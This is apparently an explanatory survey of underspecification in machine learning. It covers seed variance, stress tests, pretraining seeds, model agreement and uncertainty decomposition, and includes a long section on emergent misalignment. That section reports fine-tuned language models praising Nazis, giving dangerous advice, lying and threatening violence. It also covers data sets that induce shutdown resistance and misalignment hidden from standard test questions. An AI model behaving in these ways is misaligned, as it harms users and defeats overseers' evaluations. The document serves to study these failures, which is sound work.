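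On hard prediction problems, models with similar test error can differ much more. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) forecast how strongly share prices would fluctuate, using four network architectures and three optimisers. In one experiment, they trained each architecture with all three optimisers from the same starting weights and with the data in the same order. The forecasts differed between optimisers by 5 to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the models' errors differed by less than 0.7%. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimiser changed the forecasts more than repeating the training with either optimiser did.

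A smaller set of near-optimal models can disagree more than a larger one. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five data sets, changing only the starting weights, the order of the data or which units dropout disabled. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer near-optimal models than the other changes, but those models disagreed more.

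### Testing for required behaviour

A stress test checks a requirement that the ordinary held-out score doesn't cover. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds, which need different amounts of new data.

The easiest way to find differences between models that pass the same test is to split the existing test set into subgroups and score the models on each one separately. For a sign recogniser, developers could compare images taken at dusk with images taken at noon, or rare signs with common ones. This only works for features that somebody has recorded, and small groups give noisy scores. In a test set of skin photographs, D'Amour and colleagues had only 109 images for one skin type, too few for reliable conclusions.

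Developers can also test on data that differ from the training data in a specific way. They might add artificial snow to the test images or photograph signs in January. Such a test gives an average score under the new conditions, but the average can hide which inputs caused the errors.

A more direct test uses matched pairs, in which developers change one thing about an input and check whether this affects the output as it should. For example, they could compare a model's answers for a photograph of a sign and the same photograph with a sticker added. The sticker doesn't change the sign's meaning, so if the answers differ, developers can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct label.

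### Fifty networks and a thousand genetic predictors

D'Amour and colleagues retrained each model several times while changing something arbitrary, usually the random seed. They confirmed that the held-out scores stayed nearly equal and then ran stress tests. They examined how much the stress-test results varied, whether held-out scores predicted them, and whether the differences were larger than chance would produce.

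For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet photo collection. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection. The stress tests used ImageNet images with the highest level of artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection of photos of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

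| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the copies of ResNet-50 varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test images, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points, so the copies really did differ. Their scores on ordinary images were of little use for predicting which copy would score highest on pixelated ones. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

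However, most of the loss in accuracy was common to all copies. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, far more than the spread between seeds, so even the best of the 50 networks classified pixelated images poorly. BiT, the larger network, did far better on these tests but still showed underspecification.

In the genetic experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used linear models rather than neural networks. They built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are inherited together in clusters and carry almost the same information, so analysts usually keep one from each cluster. Each model used a different selection. The models performed about equally well on British people like those in the training data, but their performance varied much more on people the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between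 performance in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking in both and 0 no relation. A popular rule for choosing the variants did slightly better than random selection in the British group and no better in the other.

Researchers pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task. On a task of judging whether two sentences mean similar things, the models' scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then used matched sentences about a man, a woman and a person with some profession to measure how closely each model's associations between gender and profession followed US employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer who trained one model and checked only its score wouldn't have known whether it relied heavily on gender stereotypes.

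### A lottery among 278 pretraining runs

Many developers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it for their task. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) studied how much the random seed used in pretraining affects what a model can learn afterwards. Yang and Park built an artificial world of 5,175 cities and trained small language models on statements about it, such as the distance between two cities. The text named each city by a code and never gave its coordinates, so the models had to infer a map. The 278 runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data.

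Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each connect two cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The cross-group test combined cities from both groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

The final pretraining losses lay within a 5% band. After fine-tuning, half of the models got at least 89% of new within-group cases right. Their best accuracy on cross-group cases ranged from 7% to 50%. Chance accuracy is 6%, and models whose pretraining never related the two groups reached up to 20%. Yang and Park therefore counted only scores above 20.5% as evidence of generalising across groups. Of the 278 runs, 216 failed to meet this threshold, and only 15 reached 30%.

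Pretraining loss predicted scores only weakly, with a correlation of −0.41. Only two of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the best 15. To remove the small differences in loss, Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 runs from the point where each first reached the same held-out loss. Their scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated strongly (0.84) with the same runs' scores from the end of pretraining.

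Another control separated the randomness of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned seven pretrained models 14 times each, and the pretraining seed accounted for 90% of the variance in the results. This figure is inflated because they chose the seven models to cover the whole range of scores. In a random sample of 43 models with ten fine-tuning runs each, it was 74%. A good result also depended on the combination of starting weights and data order. The researchers recombined these across ten seeds, and neither the weights nor the data order from a successful run reliably produced good results when the other was changed.

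Yang and Park suspected that the runs had formed different internal maps of the cities. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied the true coordinates inside the model, and cross-group accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Giving each city the coordinates of a different one left it at 0.17. Then they tried to transfer a good map. They trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's internal activations after the fifth of six layers by minimising

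$$\big\| h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}}) \big\|^2$$

where $h_5$ denotes those activations, $\theta$ the poor model's weights and $\theta_{\text{teacher}}$ the good model's weights. They kept this term during fine-tuning as well. The two models' cross-group accuracy rose from below 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead brought the outputs closer together but left accuracy at about 0.07. So a model can copy another's answers on familiar text without acquiring what the other would need for new cases.

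The transfer also worked in Pythia, a family of language models with ten public pretraining runs per size. Yang and Park taught these models facts about invented people, such as which city each person lives in and which country that city belongs to. They tested whether the models could name a person's country when the training text had never combined the two facts. The ten runs with 160 million parameters scored between 0.21 and 0.32. Copying a strong run's activations in a late layer raised the weakest run from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that only kept the model close to its own original activations reached 0.26. In models with 410 million parameters, copying late layers beat this control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying early layers did not help.

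These results are good evidence that internal differences between runs can cause later differences in behaviour, because the researchers changed the internal activations and observed the effect. They are weaker evidence of how large the problem is in practice. The cities form a synthetic world, the main models are tiny, and even the Pythia models are small by current standards. The sevenfold range compares the extremes of 278 runs, and in the random sample of 43 models the standard deviation between pretraining seeds was only 0.036. Yang and Park also found no reliable way to identify the good runs from their pretrained activations. Ordinary fine-tuning hid the difference between good and poor models, because the poor ones could fit the within-group task by reshaping their maps. When the researchers restricted this reshaping, within-group accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 and predicted cross-group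 accuracy better.

### How far independently trained models agree

Some evidence suggests that the random seed hardly matters on ordinary test data. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test set. But when Jordan split the test set in half, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their advantage came mostly from the particular images in the first half. Jordan estimated that accuracy on the full distribution of such images had a standard deviation of 0.033 points across runs.

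In the same experiment, the networks made similar numbers of mistakes, but on different images. About 36% of them classified one test image correctly, and about 61% classified another correctly. Accuracy also varied more once the data changed. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on the usual distribution and 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. This supports D'Amour and colleagues' finding that ordinary scores don't reveal differences under shift, but the spread on sketches was still small, so these differences are not always large.

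There is also a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider models that predict a number and measure their disagreement by the average squared difference between predictions, $D(f_1, f_2)$. If $\bar f$ is the average of the two models and MSE is the mean squared error, then

$$D(f_1, f_2) = 2\big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_1) + \mathrm{MSE}(f_2) - 2\,\mathrm{MSE}(\bar f)\big)$$

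Suppose the true value is 10 and the models predict 9 and 13. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, and their average, 11, has a squared error of 1. The formula gives $2(1 + 9 - 2) = 16$, which is the square of the difference between 9 and 13. So if the average prediction's squared error is only slightly below the mean of the two models' squared errors, the models must nearly agree.

Running two neural networks of size $n$ side by side and averaging their outputs gives a network of size $2n$. If both networks are close to the best possible for their size, their disagreement is therefore at most about four times the reduction in error that the best network of size $2n$ would bring. For example, if doubling the size lowers the best achievable error from 0.100 to 0.099, the disagreement is at most about 0.004. Taking square roots, the predictions differ by at most about 0.063, or a fifth of the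 typical error of 0.316. The guarantee still allows differences like those in Cortesi and colleagues' forecasts.

The theorem also assumes that training finds a nearly optimal network of the given size. Like the finite-class bound, it limits only the average disagreement over the training distribution, and rare snowy photographs have little effect on that average. If the training distribution contains no snow, the theorem allows any amount of disagreement on snowy photographs. However, Eaton and colleagues cite other work in which agreement on shifted data rose with agreement on ordinary data across many shifts. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) reports that a predictor trained on ImageNet could estimate how much image models' internal representations would disagree on nine other data sets, but became unreliable on severely corrupted images.

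Agreement between models is also weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. Eaton and colleagues cite a study by Gorecki and Hardt in which 50 language models agreed far more often than they would have if their errors were random. Models that share an architecture, an optimiser and similar data also share much of their inductive bias, so they can all learn the same wrong rule. For example, if 50 sign recognisers all rely on the word STOP, they will probably still agree when snow covers the word, because they will all miss the sign.

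Retraining with new random seeds can miss other models that also fit the data. Teney and colleagues instead penalised models during training for being sensitive to the same features. In one experiment on questions about photographs, three models gave identical answers on most training and validation data but relied on different parts of the image. Choosing between such models requires information beyond the original data, such as expert knowledge or labelled examples from the new conditions.

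Khanzadeh and colleagues use disagreement between candidate explanations to decide which examples to collect. Their method lists explanations that fit the data, finds an edit for which they predict different outcomes, observes the true outcome and discards the candidates that predicted it wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates make the same prediction for every permitted edit. If the true explanation was on the list, those predictions are guaranteed to be correct. For the coloured digits, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. If the true explanation was missing from the list, the guarantee could be false without warning. In one such experiment, testing 20 additional random edits exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

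## How narrow fine-tuning changes language models on other inputs

Suppose the makers of a sign recogniser fine-tune it, training it further on photographs of newly introduced signs. They want it to still recognise stop signs, but the loss measures only errors on the new photographs, so it doesn't penalise changes in how the model labels stop signs.

The gap is much larger for a language model, which accepts any text. If developers fine-tune one on 6,000 programming requests, those examples don't show how it should answer questions about medicine or about a quarrel with a friend. But every training step changes weights that the model also uses to answer them.

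Developers can partly state the wish that everything else should stay the same. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tried adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\theta, \theta_0)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the examples. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model $\theta_0$. This penalty also limits changes that developers want. On an arithmetic task in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings, the model answered about 30% of questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and none after fine-tuning with the penalty.

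### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning had changed a model's behavior far outside the topic it was trained on. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. No user in the data asked for insecure code, and no answer mentioned the flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as trained. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, and a later version of the work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

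The researchers used two control data sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither had the same effect, according to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), so training on insecure code was not enough to cause it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in code.

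In the best-known result, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which better indicates how the model answers a typical question of this kind.

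Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They compared how versions of each model trained on insecure code and on secure code completed 240 unfinished sentences. When a sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust, DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, but the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. The effect recurred in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it with both random seeds. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters.

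Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger for misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became significantly misaligned, although many of the test sentences concerned harm and safety, which are close to the training topic. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got more misalignment from wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance than from insecure code. They also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns only from scores on its own answers and sees no bad examples written by someone else.

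### Bird names and economics lessons

Harmless data can have side effects too. In a later paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on outdated names of birds, and the models began to answer as though it were the 19th century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such data sets. For eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing like someone from the 19th century, they found 6,575 ordinary-seeming sets of about 150 questions and answers that made a small model show these behaviours more often.

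Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the data and pick the side effect from the list of eight. In 63% of trials, the researchers picked a behaviour that the data induced. Guessing would have been right in 50%, because most of the data sets induced several of the behaviours. A frontier language model was right in 86%, though much of its advantage came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which was true of two thirds of the sets. Because the search was looking for surprising data, we can't infer from the large number of finds how often an ordinary data set has such effects. Many of the effects were also small.

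*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) examines fine-tuning data that a company might plausibly use. The researchers wrote 200 economics questions and had a language model answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced viewpoint, in dry academic prose that didn't mention parties or politicians. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked it about other topics, such as criminal justice, the environment and holiday plans.

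Graham and colleagues had the original and fine-tuned models answer each question several times, and another model scored every answer on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a question is the fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's, so a negative shift is a move to the right. *Breadth* is the range of topics on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. *Amplification* is how much the shift exceeds the one produced by showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt.

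Fine-tuning on right-leaning answers about economics moved the model 0.186 to the right on other topics, and fine-tuning on left-leaning ones moved it 0.168 to the left. Fine-tuning on everyday business questions about pricing and investment had about three quarters of this effect. Five examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics but usually much less of it on other topics, so fine-tuning did more than elicit what a few examples already could. Even fine-tuning on balanced answers moved the model to the right.

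Graham and colleagues call this *ideological generalisation*, but some of their results fit that name poorly. When asked leading questions meant to draw out hard-left views, the right-trained model scored 0.31 for extremity, up from 0.11 before training and not far below the left-trained model's 0.37. It may have become more willing to go along with leading questions of any kind. The models also changed their answers about literal directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The share of "right", "clockwise" and similar choices rose from 47% to 54% after training on right-leaning economics and fell to 42% after training on left-leaning economics. This looks more like word association than ideology. In Gemma-3, a smaller open model, the shifts were only 0.04 and 0.09.

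### Why the change spreads

One explanation is that a broad change is easier for the network to make than a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Kaczér and colleagues, found that becoming harmful in general takes smaller changes to the weights than becoming harmful on only one topic, and gives a more stable result. To be harmful only about medicine, a model has to learn both the harmful behaviour and to limit it to medicine. A training method biased towards small changes will therefore tend to make the model harmful in general.

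This requires that a narrow solution exists and that ordinary training does not produce it. Kaczér and colleagues provide evidence for both. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad answers in four fields, with and without ordinary conversations making up 5% of the data. They chose conversations to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table shows the percentages of misaligned answers, each from a single run.

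| Training topic | General questions, bad data only | General questions, 5% added | Training topic, bad data only | Training topic, 5% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 |
| Law | 25.3 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Medicine | 19.8 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 18.2 |

With the added conversations, the model learned the bad behaviour on the training topic just as well but showed little of it on general questions. So the network can represent something close to the narrow solution.

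Schreiber and Goldstein saved models at intervals during training on insecure code and found that the ones that became misaligned did so late, after learning 93% of the coding task on average. This complicates the explanation above, because harmful answers should appear early if the broad solution is simply the first one that training reaches. Training may instead end up at the broad solution if it continues for long enough. In training on medical advice, however, misalignment appeared early, and stopping sooner could not prevent it without losing much of what the model learned of the task.

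A second explanation involves pretraining. In internet text, characters who give dangerous advice in one passage are often unpleasant in others. A model that has learned this pattern can fit bad medical advice by behaving more like such a character. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features, on activity from pretraining text. Then they checked which of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice.

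The feature that stood out, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responded most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers. This is good evidence that the feature can cause the behaviour. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned after fine-tuning, so the effect isn't just the loss of safety training.

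In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues dispute that all these models share one bad character. They measured the direction in which each fine-tuning moved a model's internal activity towards harmful answers. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised the rate to 15.3%. However, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention heads (components that pass information between words) were in the same places in every fine-tuned model it examined. The two results are compatible because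 the same components can carry different signals.

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, and therefore predictable. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the original model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 other prompts, then used it to measure how far each of the 822 was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data set. Models that were only instructed to be evil, without fine-tuning, showed no such consistent pattern.

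The correlation is strong, but Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of prompts at similar distances and reported the result from each network's best layer. In a harder test, adding random tokens to the end of a question sometimes changed the harmfulness of the answers by 50 points or more on a 100-point scale, and distance barely predicted which additions would do so.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, but the explanations conflict less than their proponents suggest. Pretraining determines which prompts a model treats as similar, so it also shapes the distances that Li and colleagues measured. Those distances indicate where harmful answers will appear, but not why vulnerable code should teach a model malice rather than carelessness. The most plausible explanation is the connections the model learned in pretraining, and the finding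 about small weight changes would explain why training doesn't confine the malice to code.

### Whether this is underspecification

The fine-tuning examples don't specify how the model should answer other prompts. Underspecification in the strict sense also requires that the same training procedure could produce models that do equally well on the task but behave differently on other prompts. If so, some runs should produce models that give bad financial advice but remain harmless on everything else.

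In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using different schedules for the size of the training steps. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had the lower training loss and also gave better answers to unrelated questions. The largest advantage in answer quality was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but only about 2 points on 320 questions, so the apparently good runs had mostly been lucky on the small test.

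The search varied only the schedule, on one model and one data set. Every run also started from the same pretrained network, but in the study of 278 pretraining runs, most of the variation came from pretraining.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, covered more ground, with five models and many training settings. They compared the rate of unsafe answers on the training topic, $p_{\text{ID}}$, with the rate on another topic, $p_{\text{OOD}}$, and found that the two approximately follow

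$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{OOD}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{ID}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2). For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, this line accounted for 97% of the variance. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the penalty on large weights mostly moved a model along the line. These settings could reduce unsafe answers elsewhere mainly by making the model learn less of its task.

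Restricting training to certain layers did change the slope $\beta$, which was 0.63 after training only the first three layers and 0.37 after training only the last three. If $\alpha$ were −0.5 in both cases, a model that gave unsafe answers to 98% of medical questions would give them to about 78% of do-it-yourself questions with the steeper slope and 59% with the shallower one. But choosing different layers changes the training procedure, as does adding conversations to the data, so neither result shows that one fixed procedure could produce both kinds of model.

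Some evidence suggests that results vary between training runs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, three models were significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other, although two runs per model are too few to tell much. Ye and colleagues found that some of the side effects they had observed disappeared when they repeated the training on the same data.

Present evidence suggests that emergent misalignment comes more from inductive bias than from arbitrary differences between runs, so it is mostly not underspecification in the strict sense. The bad examples permit a nearly narrow solution, but ordinary fine-tuning consistently favours a broad one. Developers who retrain with several seeds and compare the results would therefore probably miss the problem, because the runs would tend to share it.

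### Uneven effects and mixed data

Even a badly affected model answers many questions normally. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, average harmlessness ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100 depending on the question. A short list of test questions can therefore make a model look much better or worse than it is. The model's internal activity on a question, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted between 20% and 50% of such variation between questions.

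Mixing ordinary data into the training set is the most obvious remedy, but results differ. Wang and colleagues kept the size of the data set fixed and found that misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that adding unrelated conversations reduced misalignment only slightly in some cases and never eliminated it. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics answers with an equal amount of general data, the left-trained model kept about half its shift and remained significantly changed on all ten political topics, compared with two for the right-trained model.

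Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing helpful conversations into the training data can hide misalignment instead of removing it. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25% when the same questions included an instruction to answer inside a Python template, which resembles the training data. With the template, the rate was still 22% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. On individual questions, a larger share of insecure code sometimes led to fewer misaligned answers. The educational control from the original study also hid misalignment in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers when the prompt mentioned educational purposes.

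In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. In the training data, fish recipes were poisonous and other recipes were safe, but no examples showed whether to treat a conversation about fishing like a fish recipe. Mixed data can therefore teach a model to limit the bad behaviour without specifying the limits.

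Training on good data afterwards can also leave misalignment that standard test questions miss. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated misaligned answers to their test questions by training on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. Kaczér and colleagues measured their large reductions on the eight original questions in three formats each, so they too may have missed misaligned answers that appear only when the prompt contains a cue from the training data.

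## Kinds of uncertainty about a model's output

Suppose a road sign recogniser gives equal probabilities to a 30 km/h limit and an 80 km/h limit. The photograph may be too blurred for anyone to read, in which case the car needs a better one, or it may be clear but unlike anything in the training data, in which case the developers need different data. The output is the same in both cases. Statisticians and engineers have proposed several classifications of uncertainty to separate such cases, but these don't always agree.

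### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, is the uncertainty that remains, given the available inputs, even if one fully knows the process that generates the data. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from not knowing that process. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk et al., 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the true output $Y$ given the input $x$, and treats all other uncertainty as epistemic.

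For classification, researchers usually measure both kinds with entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. To separate the two kinds, one needs several models that are plausible given the data, each with a weight. Let $p_\theta$ be the output of model $\theta$ for the input in question and $\bar p$ the weighted average of these outputs. Then

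$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. The epistemic term, called mutual information, is how much one would expect to learn about the answer by finding out which model is right. It is large when the models disagree.

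The table applies the formula to two equally weighted models that decide whether a sign shows 30 or 80.

| Probability of "30" from each model | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% and 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both models assign 50% to each answer, knowing which model is right wouldn't reduce the uncertainty, so the whole bit is aleatoric. When they assign 100% to opposite answers, neither prediction has any entropy, and knowing which model is right would remove all the uncertainty, so the whole bit is epistemic.

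In the bottom row both terms are zero, even if the sign actually shows 80. The formula uses only the models' own probabilities, so it can't reflect a mistake that all of them share. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive a version with a third term for the gap between the models' average output and the true probabilities. For two models that are certain of the wrong answer, this term is infinite under the usual logarithmic loss. But calculating it requires the true probabilities, which are unknown for a new input.

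Researchers also disagree about what the epistemic term should measure. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) discusses the case in which only two models remain, each certain of the opposite outcome. Measured by mutual information, epistemic uncertainty is highest in this case. But *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) proposed axioms under which epistemic uncertainty falls as the set of possible models shrinks, so it should be close to zero when only two are left. It should be highest for a learner that considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, but mutual information gives that learner only 0.28 bits. The two sides measure different things, since a person can know very little about which model is right and still have little to gain from finding out.

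In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic terms are often hard to tell apart. The ICLR Blogposts article cites a comparison of twelve estimation methods by Mucsányi and colleagues, in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. This is partly because a finite number of models cannot produce every combination of the two values, as Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*. For example, if two models give an average probability of 95%, they disagree most when one gives 100% and the other 90%. The total uncertainty is 0.29 bits, and at least 0.23 of that counts as aleatoric, whatever its real cause. Twenty models could reach the same average if 19 gave 100% and one gave 0%, which would make all of the uncertainty epistemic.

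### Whether more data removes epistemic uncertainty

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more data can remove. In an influential 2017 paper, Kendall and Gal described it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still describes it as uncertainty that collecting more samples can resolve. This definition also affects active learning, in which developers choose which new examples to label. They often choose inputs with high epistemic uncertainty because they expect labels there to help most.

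Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to prove that this definition conflicts with the usual measure. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Before any data arrive, a fair coin toss sets a hidden value $J$ to 0 or 1. Every label at $X = 1$ equals $J$, while each label at $X = 0$ is a fresh coin toss independent of $J$. All the training data lie at $X = 0$, and the model has to predict the label at $X = 1$.

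With no data, $J$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the total uncertainty about the label at $X = 1$ is 1 bit. $J$ determines that label, so the aleatoric term is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. A million training examples at $X = 0$ would leave the epistemic term at exactly 1 bit, because their labels are unrelated coin tosses that carry no information about $J$. A single label observed at $X = 1$ reveals $J$ and brings the epistemic term to zero.

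A classification therefore cannot both equate epistemic uncertainty with mutual information and define it as the part that vanishes with more training data. By the first criterion, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic and the aleatoric term is zero. But more training data never removes that bit, so by the second criterion it would have to be aleatoric.

The example is extreme because the training data never include $X = 1$. If a share $\eta$ of them did, the expected epistemic uncertainty after $n$ training examples would be $(1-\eta)^n$ bits, which is the probability that none of them has $X = 1$. More data would then eventually remove almost all of the uncertainty, but this could take many examples. If one example in a thousand has $X = 1$, an average of 0.37 bits remains after 1,000 examples and less than 0.01 after 5,000.

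Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the hidden value. *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source, and *mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears only with data from a different source. In a noisier version of the example, labels at $X = 1$ match $J$ only 90% of the time, so about 0.47 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and 0.53 are mechanism-reducible, as in the table's row for 90% and 10%.

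Changes to road signs are a realistic example. If the authorities introduce a new sign, a model can't learn its meaning from photographs of the old signs, however many there are, but one labelled photograph of the new sign removes nearly all the uncertainty about what it means. Snow is less clear-cut, because a model can still learn something from photographs without snow about the shapes that snow partly hides.

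Young accepts that most practitioners, if asked, would reply that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. But Young answers that whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data one may collect, which is the point of the three-part division. Besides, researchers commonly follow the literal definition in practice. For instance, they check an estimator of epistemic uncertainty by showing that its values fall as the training set grows, and some estimators have this decline built into their formula.

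The reply seems right about what people mean, so the theorem refutes a careless wording more than a belief. Its practical consequence still holds. A developer who sees a high epistemic value doesn't learn from it whether to collect more data or different data. (Young also shows that disagreement between separately trained networks can fail to track the epistemic term at all.)

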